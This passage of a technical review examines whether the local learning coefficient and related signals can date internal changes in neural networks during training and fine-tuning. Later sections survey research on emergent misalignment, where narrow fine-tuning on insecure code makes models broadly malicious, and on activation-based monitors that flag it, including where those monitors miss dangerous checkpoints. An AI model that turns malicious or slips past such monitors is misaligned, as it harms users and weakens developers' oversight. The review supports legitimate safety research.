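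The theory gives a reason to expect this. To store a weight, a computer has to round it to a grid. If the data constrain the weights loosely, a coarse grid will still contain a setting with almost the same loss. For a model with $d$ weights and a permitted loss increase of $\epsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon.$$

The main test was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance by eye, because the loss started to climb steeply at about that point, and found similar patterns at other tolerances. Over a large range of checkpoints, this minimum rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), though the fits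 leave out some checkpoints that did not follow the line.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. Replacing weight matrices with products of thinner ones mostly became harder as the LLC rose, but in the largest model the relationship flattened late in training. Checkpoints with a higher LLC also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. When every weight received the same amount of noise, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights changed in size during training. Urdshals and colleagues also removed attention heads at random and retrained the model, but the curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

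Urdshals and colleagues take the agreement as an independent check that the estimates capture something meaningful in large models. The check is useful, but the estimates probably measure how well a model withstands large disturbances, which is a looser quantity than the LLC. The rounding test disturbs all the weights and measures how much the loss rises, as SGLD does. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. They used $n\beta = 30$, so an estimate of 100 means that the average SGLD draw had a loss 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. This is more than six times the increase they allowed in the compression tests, and it fits the finding by Ji and colleagues that such draws do not preserve the model's predictions.

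A signal can track this kind of complexity very well and still be useless for dating a mechanism. In models with more than 70 million weights, the LLC estimate rose smoothly throughout the period studied. Urdshals and colleagues note that the quantization limit gives similar curves whether it is plotted against the training step or the LLC. Two quantities that both rise steadily will fit a straight line fairly well even if they are unrelated. For example, the logarithm and the square root of the step number have an $R^2$ of 0.94 across steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 90,000. To support dating, a sudden change in the LLC would have to coincide with a sudden change in compressibility, and the smooth curves contain no sudden change to test.

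Pythia-1B was one of these models, and its eighth-layer heads changed roles in bracket matching during the same stretch of training. The LLC estimates used general text, where bracket matching contributes little to the loss, so this change would hardly show in a whole-model curve. Repeating the estimates on narrower data would take about 700 GPU-hours per dataset for a curve with 200 checkpoints, since a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one high-end GPU.

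## What does the coefficient mean when training starts from a pretrained model?

Training from scratch involves one loss, so each checkpoint has one LLC. Fine-tuning involves both the pretraining loss $L_0$ and the fine-tuning loss $L_1$, so each checkpoint has an LLC for the pretraining data, $\lambda_0$, and another for the fine-tuning data, $\lambda_1$. Very few experiments have measured either during fine-tuning, so most of what we can say about them follows from the definitions.

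### Two losses, and a start that is not a minimum

Wang and colleagues define the data-refined LLC for any dataset, provided that no nearby weights have a lower loss on that dataset. A pretrained model may roughly meet this condition for $L_0$ but not for $L_1$, which fine-tuning can still reduce. By the end of fine-tuning, the model usually roughly meets it for $L_1$ but no longer for $L_0$. Neither LLC is therefore defined throughout the run, although the estimator returns a number for both at every checkpoint.

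A model with one weight shows what those numbers can look like. Suppose $L_0 = 0.05\,w^2$ and $L_1 = 0.05\,(w-1)^2$, so fine-tuning moves the weight from 0 to 1 and the curvature never changes. With $n\beta = 30$ and weak localization, each estimate is 1/2 minus 30 times the loss at the checkpoint:

| $w$ | Estimate on pretraining data | Estimate on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
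| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The exact LLC is 1/2 at both minima. The curves cross halfway, but the crossing shows only that one loss fell while the other rose, not that one mechanism replaced another.

The same thing can happen in a large model. Gradient descent from pretrained weights tends to find solutions close to them, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If the sampler moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, chains from different checkpoints cover the same region and have the same average loss. The estimates then differ only through the loss that the estimator subtracts:

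$$\hat\lambda_1(w_t) - \hat\lambda_1(w_0) \approx n\beta\,\bigl(L_1(w_0) - L_1(w_t)\bigr).$$

The LLC curve is then an inverted loss curve. With $n\beta = 30$, a fall of 0.5 in the fine-tuning loss raises the estimate by 15, more than the rise of 8.62 that Hoogland and colleagues measured, at a somewhat lower $n\beta$, while induction heads formed. Plotting the average loss over the draws, without subtracting anything, tests for this problem. If that curve is flat, the LLC estimate gives no information beyond the ordinary loss.

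Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates away from minima, and suggest the reason may be that training from scratch keeps a network in a "stably evolving equilibrium". If so, we should least expect that equilibrium to hold at the step where the data suddenly change.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer another explanation for estimates that work away from a minimum. They break a distribution of token sequences into patterns, called modes, and rank these by strength. Under certain assumptions about the model's gradients, they show that the estimator barely responds to modes below a threshold strength, which $n\beta$ controls. A checkpoint that has learned all but the weak modes can therefore behave like a minimum for the estimator.

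This is less reassuring for fine-tuning. If the new data contain strong patterns that the model has not learned, the checkpoint is not close to a minimum even in this looser sense. If the new patterns are weak, the estimate may be reliable but not show that the model has learned them.

A more direct remedy, which Ji and colleagues used in Pythia-1B, is to replace the loss with the KL divergence from the network's own outputs, so that every checkpoint is a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same divergence to measure the volume of weight settings around a network. In fine-tuning, this change would remove the false crossing in the one-weight example. The dataset then supplies only the inputs, and the coefficient measures how tightly the weights fix what the model does now, including behaviour that fine-tuning is about to remove.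 This seems the better quantity for dating a reorganization, since the aim is to find out how the current model handles a given kind of input.

### Short runs and small datasets

Fine-tuning can take far fewer steps than the sampling meant to measure it. In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers for 100 steps and ran each sampling chain for 3,000. They ran the chains on the pretraining data. If they had used the same settings on the 9,600 images of their larger fine-tuning set, each sampling step would have had an effective learning rate of about 0.0001, the same rate they used to fine-tune most of the network. Each chain would then have contained 30 times as much gradient descent as the fine-tuning run. A chain started at step 0 could largely complete the fine-tuning by itself, so its average loss would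 provide little information about the weights at step 0.

Small datasets cause a different problem. The LLC is defined by the population loss, but the estimator uses the loss on a finite sample, and a model can memorize a small sample. Each memorized example constrains the weights, so $\hat\lambda_1$ can rise even when the model has learned nothing general. In the grokking experiments, the LLC peaked after the networks had memorized their training set. A similar peak in fine-tuning could mark the start of overfitting.

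The number of training examples can also limit the estimate. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) estimated the coefficient for LoRA fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model. They adapted one weight matrix at a time to predict how similar two sentences are, and replaced the model with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. The standard formula gives 6,112 for a rank-8 adapter of this size, but all the estimates were below 256. The training set had 512 sentence pairs, and each pair constrains a single output, so the pairs can constrain at most 512 directions in the linear approximation, each of which adds 1/2 to the coefficient. The limit is looser for text generation, where one example contains many tokens, but a low value may still reflect a small dataset rather than a simple mechanism.

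### Predicting how well a checkpoint adapts

Munn and Wei use the two losses for another purpose, which is to choose the pretraining checkpoint that will fine-tune best. They apply the free energy formula to the fine-tuning data. Let $K_0$ and $K_1$ be the pretraining and fine-tuning losses measured from the lowest value any predictor could reach, and let $n_1$ be the number of fine-tuning examples. The downstream free energy of a checkpoint $w^*$ is

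$$F_1(w^*) = -\log\int_B e^{-n_1K_1(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; n_1K_1(w_1^*) + \lambda_1\log n_1,$$

where $B$ is a ball around the checkpoint and $w_1^*$ is the best setting for the new task inside it. The first term measures fit, and is low if good weights for the new task lie nearby. The second measures complexity, and is low if there are many such weights. A checkpoint with a low total should adapt well.

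Developers often don't have the fine-tuning data during pretraining, so Munn and Wei look for a substitute that uses only pretraining data. Let $R$ be the largest factor by which any example is more common in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data. Their result is

$$K_1(w_1^*) + \lambda_1\frac{\log n_1}{n_1} \;\le\; R\,K_0(w^*) + c + \lambda_0\frac{\log n_1}{n_1},$$

where $c$ depends on the two distributions but not on the checkpoint. Minimizing the right-hand side then keeps the left-hand side low.

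The result assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the pretraining loss, that $R$ is finite, and that $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_0$. If the pretraining images are all of horses and the fine-tuning images are all of cars, $R$ is infinite and the bound is useless. The condition $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_0$ is a problem for studying mechanisms because it assumes part of what a detector would have to measure. This condition could fail if the new task needs a component that the pretraining data hardly constrain.

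The proof also has a gap, because it replaces a ratio of probabilities with its maximum inside an average whose terms can be negative. This is valid if the two datasets differ only in their inputs, but it can fail if the right answers change as well, as they do when a language model is turned into an assistant. Suppose two answers are equally common in pretraining, the model gives them probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and only the first occurs in fine-tuning. If no nearby weights do better, the left-hand side is $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ for large $n_1$, but the right-hand side is only 0.73.

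The bound does give a rule for weighing loss against complexity. In the earlier example, the solution with the lower LLC had the lower free energy for up to about 4,170 examples. For two checkpoints with the same differences in pretraining loss and LLC, the rule favors the one with the lower LLC up to the same limit if $R = 1$, but only up to about 280 fine-tuning examples if $R = 10$. A low pretraining loss therefore matters more when the fine-tuning data differ greatly from the pretraining data.

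Munn and Wei tested the substitute on ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 64 classes of small images, varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum, and fine-tuned it on 20 other classes. In a second test, the model had to learn five new classes from five images each. The table shows how three measurements on the pretrained networks correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning, across 85 checkpoints:

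| Measurement before fine-tuning | Accuracy, 20 classes | Accuracy, five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity (how strongly outputs vary with inputs) | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse (how tightly each class clusters) | −0.632 | −0.188 |

A VGG-16 network pretrained on a different image collection showed the same pattern. The free energy's advantage over the other measurements is large in the second test and small in the first. The 85 checkpoints come from 17 training settings with five seeds each, so they are not 85 independent cases. A setting such as a high learning rate could also lower the free energy and improve adaptation for separate reasons. The free energy includes the pretraining loss as well, so the correlations are not with the LLC alone, though the final losses were often similar.

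This is some of the best evidence that a quantity from singular learning theory can be useful for studying fine-tuning, but it concerns how well a checkpoint adapts, not when a mechanism changes. Munn and Wei compute one number before fine-tuning starts and compare it with the accuracy at the end. The same accuracy could come from strengthening, redirecting or replacing a mechanism, at any step. Tracking the downstream free energy through the run might not reveal when the change happened either, because if the ball is large enough to contain the whole run, the best weights inside it are nearly the same at every checkpoint.

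Nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition before it happens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. It describes the evidence so far as largely retrospective, with researchers waiting until after training to match transitions to known events.

### What LoRA does to the coefficient

LoRA raises a further problem, because it changes which weights can vary. The simplest adapter adds $ba^\top$ to a frozen matrix $W$, where $b$ has length $m$ and $a$ has length $k$. (Here $m$ is a length, not the multiplicity.) Suppose the best change to the layer is a matrix $T$ and the loss is the squared error

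$$L = \tfrac12\lVert ba^\top - T\rVert^2.$$

Training normally starts with $b = 0$ and a random $a$, so that the layer is unchanged at first.

If no change is needed ($T = 0$), the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert b\rVert^2\lVert a\rVert^2$. Near the starting point, $\lVert a\rVert^2$ stays close to a positive constant, so the loss constrains all $m$ entries of $b$ and none of $a$, which gives an LLC of $m/2$.

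**A rank-1 change needed.** If $T = b_0a_0^\top$ is not zero, consider a small move away from the solution, $b = b_0 + \delta b$ and $a = a_0 + \delta a$. To first order, the product changes by

$$\delta b\,a_0^\top + b_0\,\delta a^\top.$$

This is zero only if $\delta b = -s\,b_0$ and $\delta a = s\,a_0$ for some number $s$, which means shrinking one vector and stretching the other to compensate. The product does not change along this curve of rescalings, so one direction is free and the other $m + k - 1$ are constrained. The LLC is therefore $(m+k-1)/2$.

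For $m = k = 4$, the two values are 2 and 3.5. An adapter of this kind is a linear network with one hidden unit. Aoyagi's formula, which Lau and colleagues used to test their estimator, gives the same values.

The LLC rises from 2 to 3.5 regardless of what the change does. Suppose the frozen layer contains one mechanism, $W = uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. Strengthening it by half requires $T = \tfrac12uv^\top$. Installing an unrelated mechanism of the same size requires $T = \tfrac12xy^\top$, where $x$ and $y$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $u$ and $v$. The LLC at the solution is 3.5 in both cases, because $W$ does not appear in the loss and a rotation turns one problem into the other. If the initial $a$ favours no direction, the two kinds of run have the same average loss and LLC at every step. No signal that depends only on the size and shape of the adapter's loss can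 distinguish them.

Larger adapters follow the same pattern. For an adapter of rank $r$ whose second matrix has full rank, the calculation gives

$$\lambda = \tfrac12\bigl(mr + \rho\,(k - r)\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank of the change that the adapter makes. With $r = 8$ and $m = k = 768$, the LLC is 3,072 for no change, rises by 380 for each additional rank, and reaches the 6,112 of the standard formula at full rank. The exact LLC of the adapter counts the rank of the change, whether the change affects old mechanisms or new ones.

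*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, LoRA training ends either at a global minimum with low rank and small weights or at a solution with high rank and large weights. The LLC of the adapter might distinguish these outcomes, although one could also compute the rank directly from the weights.

Estimates add a complication, because they depend on the size of the change as well. At the solution, $k-1$ of the constrained directions have a curvature of $\lVert b\rVert^2$, which is tiny when the adapter has made only a small change. For $m = k = 4$, $\lVert a\rVert = 1$ and $n\beta/\gamma = 30$, the quadratic formula gives:

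| $\lVert b\rVert^2$ at the solution | Exact LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 0.033 | 3.5 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.40 |

The estimate therefore rises gradually as the adapter grows, and the step at which it passes any given value depends on the sampler's settings. The exact LLC can also change while the layer computes the same function. If no change to the layer is needed and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) shrinks $a$ to zero as well, the LLC becomes the smaller of $m/2$ and $k/2$. For $m = 8$ and $k = 4$, it drops from 4 to 2.

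In a real network, the loss constrains some entries of the change more than others. Ferry and colleagues show that these constraints depend on two signals, the activations entering the adapted layer and the sensitivity of the network's final output to that layer's output. If together they reveal every change the adapter can make, the formulas above hold. Otherwise, the LLC can be lower. In a 2 by 2 example, a rank-1 adapter has an LLC of 3/2 when the data reveal all four entries, but 1 when they never reveal one of the off-diagonal entries.

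Their experiments on real fine-tuning confirm that the location of an adapter matters. They pretrained small networks on upright handwritten digits and adapted them with LoRA to digits rotated by 25 degrees. In a network with four hidden layers, the estimates fell from the first layer to the last, so a higher value in one layer than in another doesn't show that the layer changed more. The theory relies on the linear approximation, whose error was small early in fine-tuning but grew as large as the change in output. All these estimates are for adapters after fitting, so they don't show whether the coefficient changes at a particular step.

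The theory covers one adapted layer at a time. When several layers have adapters, a change in one alters the signals that reach the others, so an adapter's LLC could change because of training elsewhere in the model, as a single head's rLLC can.

### Choosing the data and the weights

Sampling only the LoRA adapter keeps the old mechanism's weights fixed. The natural fix is to merge the adapter into the original weights at each checkpoint and sample all the weights. Letting the old weights vary makes no difference in a single matrix, because the data constrain the same directions whatever the matrix contains. It can make a difference when a mechanism has separate weights for reading its input and writing its output, as an attention head does.

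Take a linear network with four inputs, two hidden units and four outputs. Each unit has a vector of reading weights and a vector of writing weights. At first, only one unit is in use, and the writing weights of the other are zero. A rank-1 adapter on the writing weights then either strengthens the first unit or brings the second into use. If the loss is the squared distance from the network's own current outputs, the formula for $\lambda$ gives these exact values:

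| Weights that vary | Before fine-tuning | First unit strengthened | Second unit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All the network's weights | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Sampling all the weights separates the two cases because the second unit's reading weights are free until the unit has an output. This assumes the second unit writes in a new direction. If it writes in the same direction as the first, the value stays at 5, and sampling all the weights also misses the change.

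The choice of data matters as much, since Wang and colleagues could tell their two induction heads apart by final rLLC only on code. In fine-tuning, the obvious comparison is the rLLC of the same head on pretraining inputs and on fine-tuning inputs, again using the model's own outputs as the reference. The definitions suggest the following readings for a head that the model used before fine-tuning:

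| What fine-tuning does | rLLC on pretraining inputs | rLLC on fine-tuning inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the head | Stays level | Stays level |
| Redirects the head to new inputs | Stays level | Rises from a low value |
| Replaces the head on the new task only | Stays level | Falls, while another head's rises |
| Replaces the head everywhere | Falls | Falls, while another head's rises |

No experiment has tested these inferences. They apply to the coefficient's exact value, so an estimate of it may still rise when fine-tuning only strengthens the head.

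The readings could help when behaviour is misleading, as with the counting "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found. The heads that do the old counting should keep a high rLLC on the new task if the model has only added a wrapper, but their rLLC should fall if it has switched to a different way of counting. Ablating those heads on the new task would test the same thing with less compute, if we already knew which heads to ablate.

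## What has been dated in real fine-tuning runs, and by which signals?

No published study appears to have followed the LLC of a language model through a fine-tuning run. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues listed applications of the LLC and related methods, and only one involved a fine-tuned model, a reward model with 9 billion weights. Munn and Wei computed free energies before fine-tuning began, and Ferry and colleagues estimated the LLC for adapters after training had finished. So the direct evidence about timing comes from other signals, mostly in runs where a model becomes misaligned.

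### A reward model with 9 billion weights

Reward models, which score a language model's answers, tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, even when a plainer answer is better. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to reduce this bias in a reward model they had fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google.

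Each training example is a pair of answers, one better than the other. If the model gives the better answer the reward $r^+$ and the other $r^-$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. To measure the bias, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three styles, from short to long and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs. The reward model was right on 87.6% of the Easy pairs but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

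Their method, called patterning, has four steps:

1. Draw weights near the trained checkpoint with SGLD, and record the loss on each of the three splits and on every training pair.
2. Compute the covariances between them. These form a matrix $\chi$ that predicts how each split's loss would respond if a given training pair counted for more.
3. Choose a target change $d\mu$, here a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Hard pairs, and find the reweighting of the data that should produce it, $\chi^{+}d\mu$, where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$.
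4. Train the reward model again on the reweighted data.

Accuracy on the Hard pairs rose by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five seeds. Accuracy on the Easy pairs fell by 14.0 points, and the overall score hardly changed. The target was designed to produce this trade, so the model became less biased without becoming more accurate overall. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A finer target with fifteen separate losses improved accuracy on the Hard pairs by less (10.2 points) but raised the overall score by 1.7. The weights computed on the 9B model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

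This is good evidence that samples from a localized posterior contain usable information about a large fine-tuned model, because the researchers tested the prediction by retraining. But they measured the susceptibilities at one trained checkpoint, and a susceptibility is a derivative with respect to the data, not the training step. It can show which examples push the model toward the bias, but to find out when the model acquired it, the researchers would have to repeat the sampling throughout training.

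### When narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several groups have tried to date its onset.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a transition during fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) describe it as the point at which misalignment becomes entrenched. Arnold and Lörch (2025) dated the change in behaviour to after the peak in the gradient norm, the length of the loss gradient. The gradient norm takes almost no extra computation to track, since training already computes the gradient. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ the gradient, so with a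 constant learning rate the peak marks roughly where the loss falls fastest. The model is learning its training task most quickly at that point, but misalignment need not follow after a fixed number of steps.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a further result from Arnold and Lörch, that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after style and persona. Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using LoRA for about 40 steps. They also trained each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. To measure it, they had another model grade completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted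 them, I would".

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came between steps 8 and 36. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. A nearly flat loss curve would therefore give no warning of the change.

These dates are rough. They mark when the difference became statistically detectable, which depends on the number of completions as well as on the model. Two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their seed gave dates of step 12 and step 24. The checkpoint spacing is also unclear, because the paper describes checkpoints every five steps but every reported date is a multiple of four.

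Park and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model's answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical data. Every two steps, another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and for malice. On the medical data, they report that hallucination led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. But they also report that hallucination began rising at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16, which is a lead of only six or seven checkpoints. The larger figure presumably compares a later feature of the curves. A developer who relied on it would expect about three times as much warning as there is between the two initial rises.

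Hallucination also rose in the mathematical runs, to scores above 60, but malice stayed near zero, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been false there. Each of the six conditions had only one run, which is too few to tell how much the lead varies between seeds.

Changes were faster still in other runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and good data. The rate of misaligned answers spiked as soon as the risky training began, then fell within 40 examples of good data, less than a third of one training step in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. A change that so few examples can undo looks more like one of the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found than a reorganization. But a second round of risky data did not bring the misalignment back, so the model had not simply returned to its earlier state. Only a causal measurement could show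 what had changed inside it.

### Why the broad solution might win

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) added a KL-divergence term to the loss so that a model learned to give bad medical advice but otherwise stayed as it was. Compared with this narrow solution, the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, had a lower loss on the training data, withstood perturbations better and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

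Robustness to perturbation is only a rough proxy for a low LLC, but if the general solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the free energy formula favours it at any number of examples. A Bayesian learner would then never switch from the narrow solution to the general one. If misalignment still appears late, as it did for Schreiber and Goldstein, the delay has to come from the path training takes. The formula could explain which solution the run reaches, but not when the change happens.

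There may also be no single general solution for a model to switch to. Soligo and colleagues found that different misaligned models converge on the same direction in their activations, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction that transfers between such models. (They are not the Li group that compared attention patterns before and after fine-tuning.) In their experiments, models were more malicious on test prompts closer to the training data in the original model's representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If that is right, a model could turn malicious on prompts near the training data earlier than on distant ones, and the date of the "transition" would depend on which prompts the researchers chose.

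### A monitor built on activations

Grading thousands of answers at every checkpoint is slow, so Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for a signal in the activations instead. They chose seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each one, they gave the original model instructions to show the trait or its opposite, and recorded the average activations $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ in one layer. The normalized difference defines a direction:

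$$d = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}.$$

During fine-tuning, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of seven directions. A regression model fitted to earlier runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

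They tested it on 36 new LoRA runs with four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, saving a checkpoint every ten steps. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by the same 6% cutoff. Nghiem and colleagues also fitted regressions to simpler signals:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
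| Total movement of the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The trait monitor raised no alarm in any of the 12 test runs that never became dangerous. A monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues) found that a lower loss on the narrow data generally went with less harmless answers to questions outside that data. This need not conflict with the poor result for the training loss, because two quantities can be correlated over a whole run without one dating a change in the other. The relation also fluctuated more once the loss was small, which is when Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear.

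The monitor did much less well as an early warning. It fired before the misalignment rate crossed the cutoff in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so two events recorded at the same checkpoint could have happened almost ten steps apart.

In a further experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, the direction of internal change distinguished harmful from benign training better than the amount did. They trained the same models on harmful and on benign answers to identical questions about extreme sports. In the LLaMA model, benign training moved the activations 72% as far as harmful training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high.

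The monitor needs extensive calibration, for which Nghiem and colleagues used 624 checkpoints whose answers another model had graded. When they applied it to full fine-tuning without recalibrating, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, partly because the activations moved as far in ten steps as they had in about 60 with LoRA. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration and 16.4% of them with it. It also failed on models that started out misaligned.

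The seven directions come from the original model, so the monitor can detect movement along existing representations but would miss a new one orthogonal to all of them. It also does not identify a mechanism, so a zero lag relative to behaviour does not show whether the circuits had changed 50 steps earlier.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses a more general measure of activations that needs no list of traits. Persistent homology treats the activations for a set of prompts as a cloud of points and records which loops appear as one connects points that are farther and farther apart. The signal is how fast this record changes between checkpoints. In every model, it peaked early in fine-tuning and then decayed, and the pattern recurred across seeds in the three models with repeated runs. The peak came later in models with about a billion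 weights than in Phi-3 and Mistral-7B.

The study compared each curve with versions that had the checkpoints in random order, to check that the peak was not just a result of the total amount of change. This control is weak because shuffling breaks up any smooth path. Weights also often move fastest early in fine-tuning. Dividing the signal by the distance the weights had moved would show whether the loops changed more than expected from that movement alone.

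### Jumps in the output

Sudden changes in a model's answers can mislead in another way. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small models on ten sentences whose correct ending competes with a near-synonym, such as "longing" with "yearning". After every gradient step, they computed

$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\,(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $G_{ig}$ and $G_{ic}$ are the cosine similarities between its embedding (the vector that represents the token) and the embeddings of the correct token $g$ and the competitor $c$. A positive $\Phi$ means the predictions lie closer to the correct token than to the competitor.

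They called a change sharp if the largest one-step change in $\Phi$ was more than five times the average. Full fine-tuning produced sharp changes for nearly every sentence. They then repeated the training with LoRA, which left the token embeddings frozen:

| Model | Sentences with a sharp jump, full fine-tuning | Sentences with a sharp jump, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
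| GPT-2-medium | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Several sentences also jumped under LoRA in Pythia-70M. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jumps arise in the softmax, the function that turns the model's scores for the tokens into probabilities, and are not transitions in the embeddings, which could not change. They have no explanation for why LLaMA behaves differently from SmolLM and GPT-2.

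The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from it. The LoRA adapters changed the attention weights, so the heads could have reorganized while the embeddings stayed fixed. The reported numbers don't support the softmax explanation either. For "longing", $\Phi$ rose by 0.69 in a step that changed the calculated score gap between the two tokens by only 0.009. If the model's actual gap had changed that little, the ratio of the two probabilities would have changed by less than 1%. But Prakash and Dontabhaktuni calculated the gap from embeddings scaled to unit length, so the actual gap may have changed far more. They also report that $\Phi$ reached 0.95 for this sentence, although their formula gives only 0.28 when "longing" has all the probability.

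The warning about output-based signals does not depend on these measurements. Suppose one token's score minus another's rises steadily from −10 to 10 over 200 steps, and no other token matters. The probability of the first token goes from 12% to 88% in 40 of those steps, and the model's top answer changes in a single step, even though the scores never change suddenly. Misalignment rates have the same weakness because they count the answers that fall below a cutoff.

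The learning rate can also produce a jump. In SmolLM-360M, the sentence ending in "purpose" changed gradually at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ but sharply at $3\times10^{-5}$. A jump that appears when each step gets 50% larger is weak evidence of a special internal event. Plotting the score gap instead of the probability or the top answer removes the softmax's distortion but not the effect of the step size.

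### Circuits through fine-tuning

Dating a reorganization, rather than a change in behaviour, requires causal measurements at many checkpoints. Chen and colleagues come closest to this in their fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They divided each of ten epochs into 20 observation steps, which allows about 200 circuits per run, and measured how far each circuit was from the initial one.

Their distance measure can grow even when existing connections only get stronger. They also measured circuit stability by extracting a circuit twice, from different random fifths of the data, and calculating the rank correlation between the two sets of causal effects. The same correlation could be used to compare circuits from different checkpoints. If every connection doubled in strength, the correlation would remain at 1 because their order wouldn't change. The stability at a single checkpoint would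 show how much disagreement comes from the extraction itself.

Chen and colleagues found that attention circuits moved much further than MLP circuits but were also much less stable. Some of the apparent migration among attention components may be noise, because the distance adds up absolute differences, so random errors in the estimated effects increase it.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) follows a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model as it continues pretraining on new text. The study extracted circuits for recalling facts, using a gradient-based estimate of each connection's causal effect. Their overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept declining. The circuits' performance, measured by whether the right token was among the top ten predictions, rose and fell between epochs. This looks like ongoing replacement of the original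 circuit, but because the study extracted only one circuit per epoch, the initial drop can be dated only to the first epoch.

A larger change occurred in OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose pretraining ended with about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a falling learning rate. This final stage resembles fine-tuning in its narrower data, though not in its length. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper's ablation measure of how much the model needs this circuit fell from between 50% and 70% during the main part of pretraining to between 9% and 13% after the final stage.

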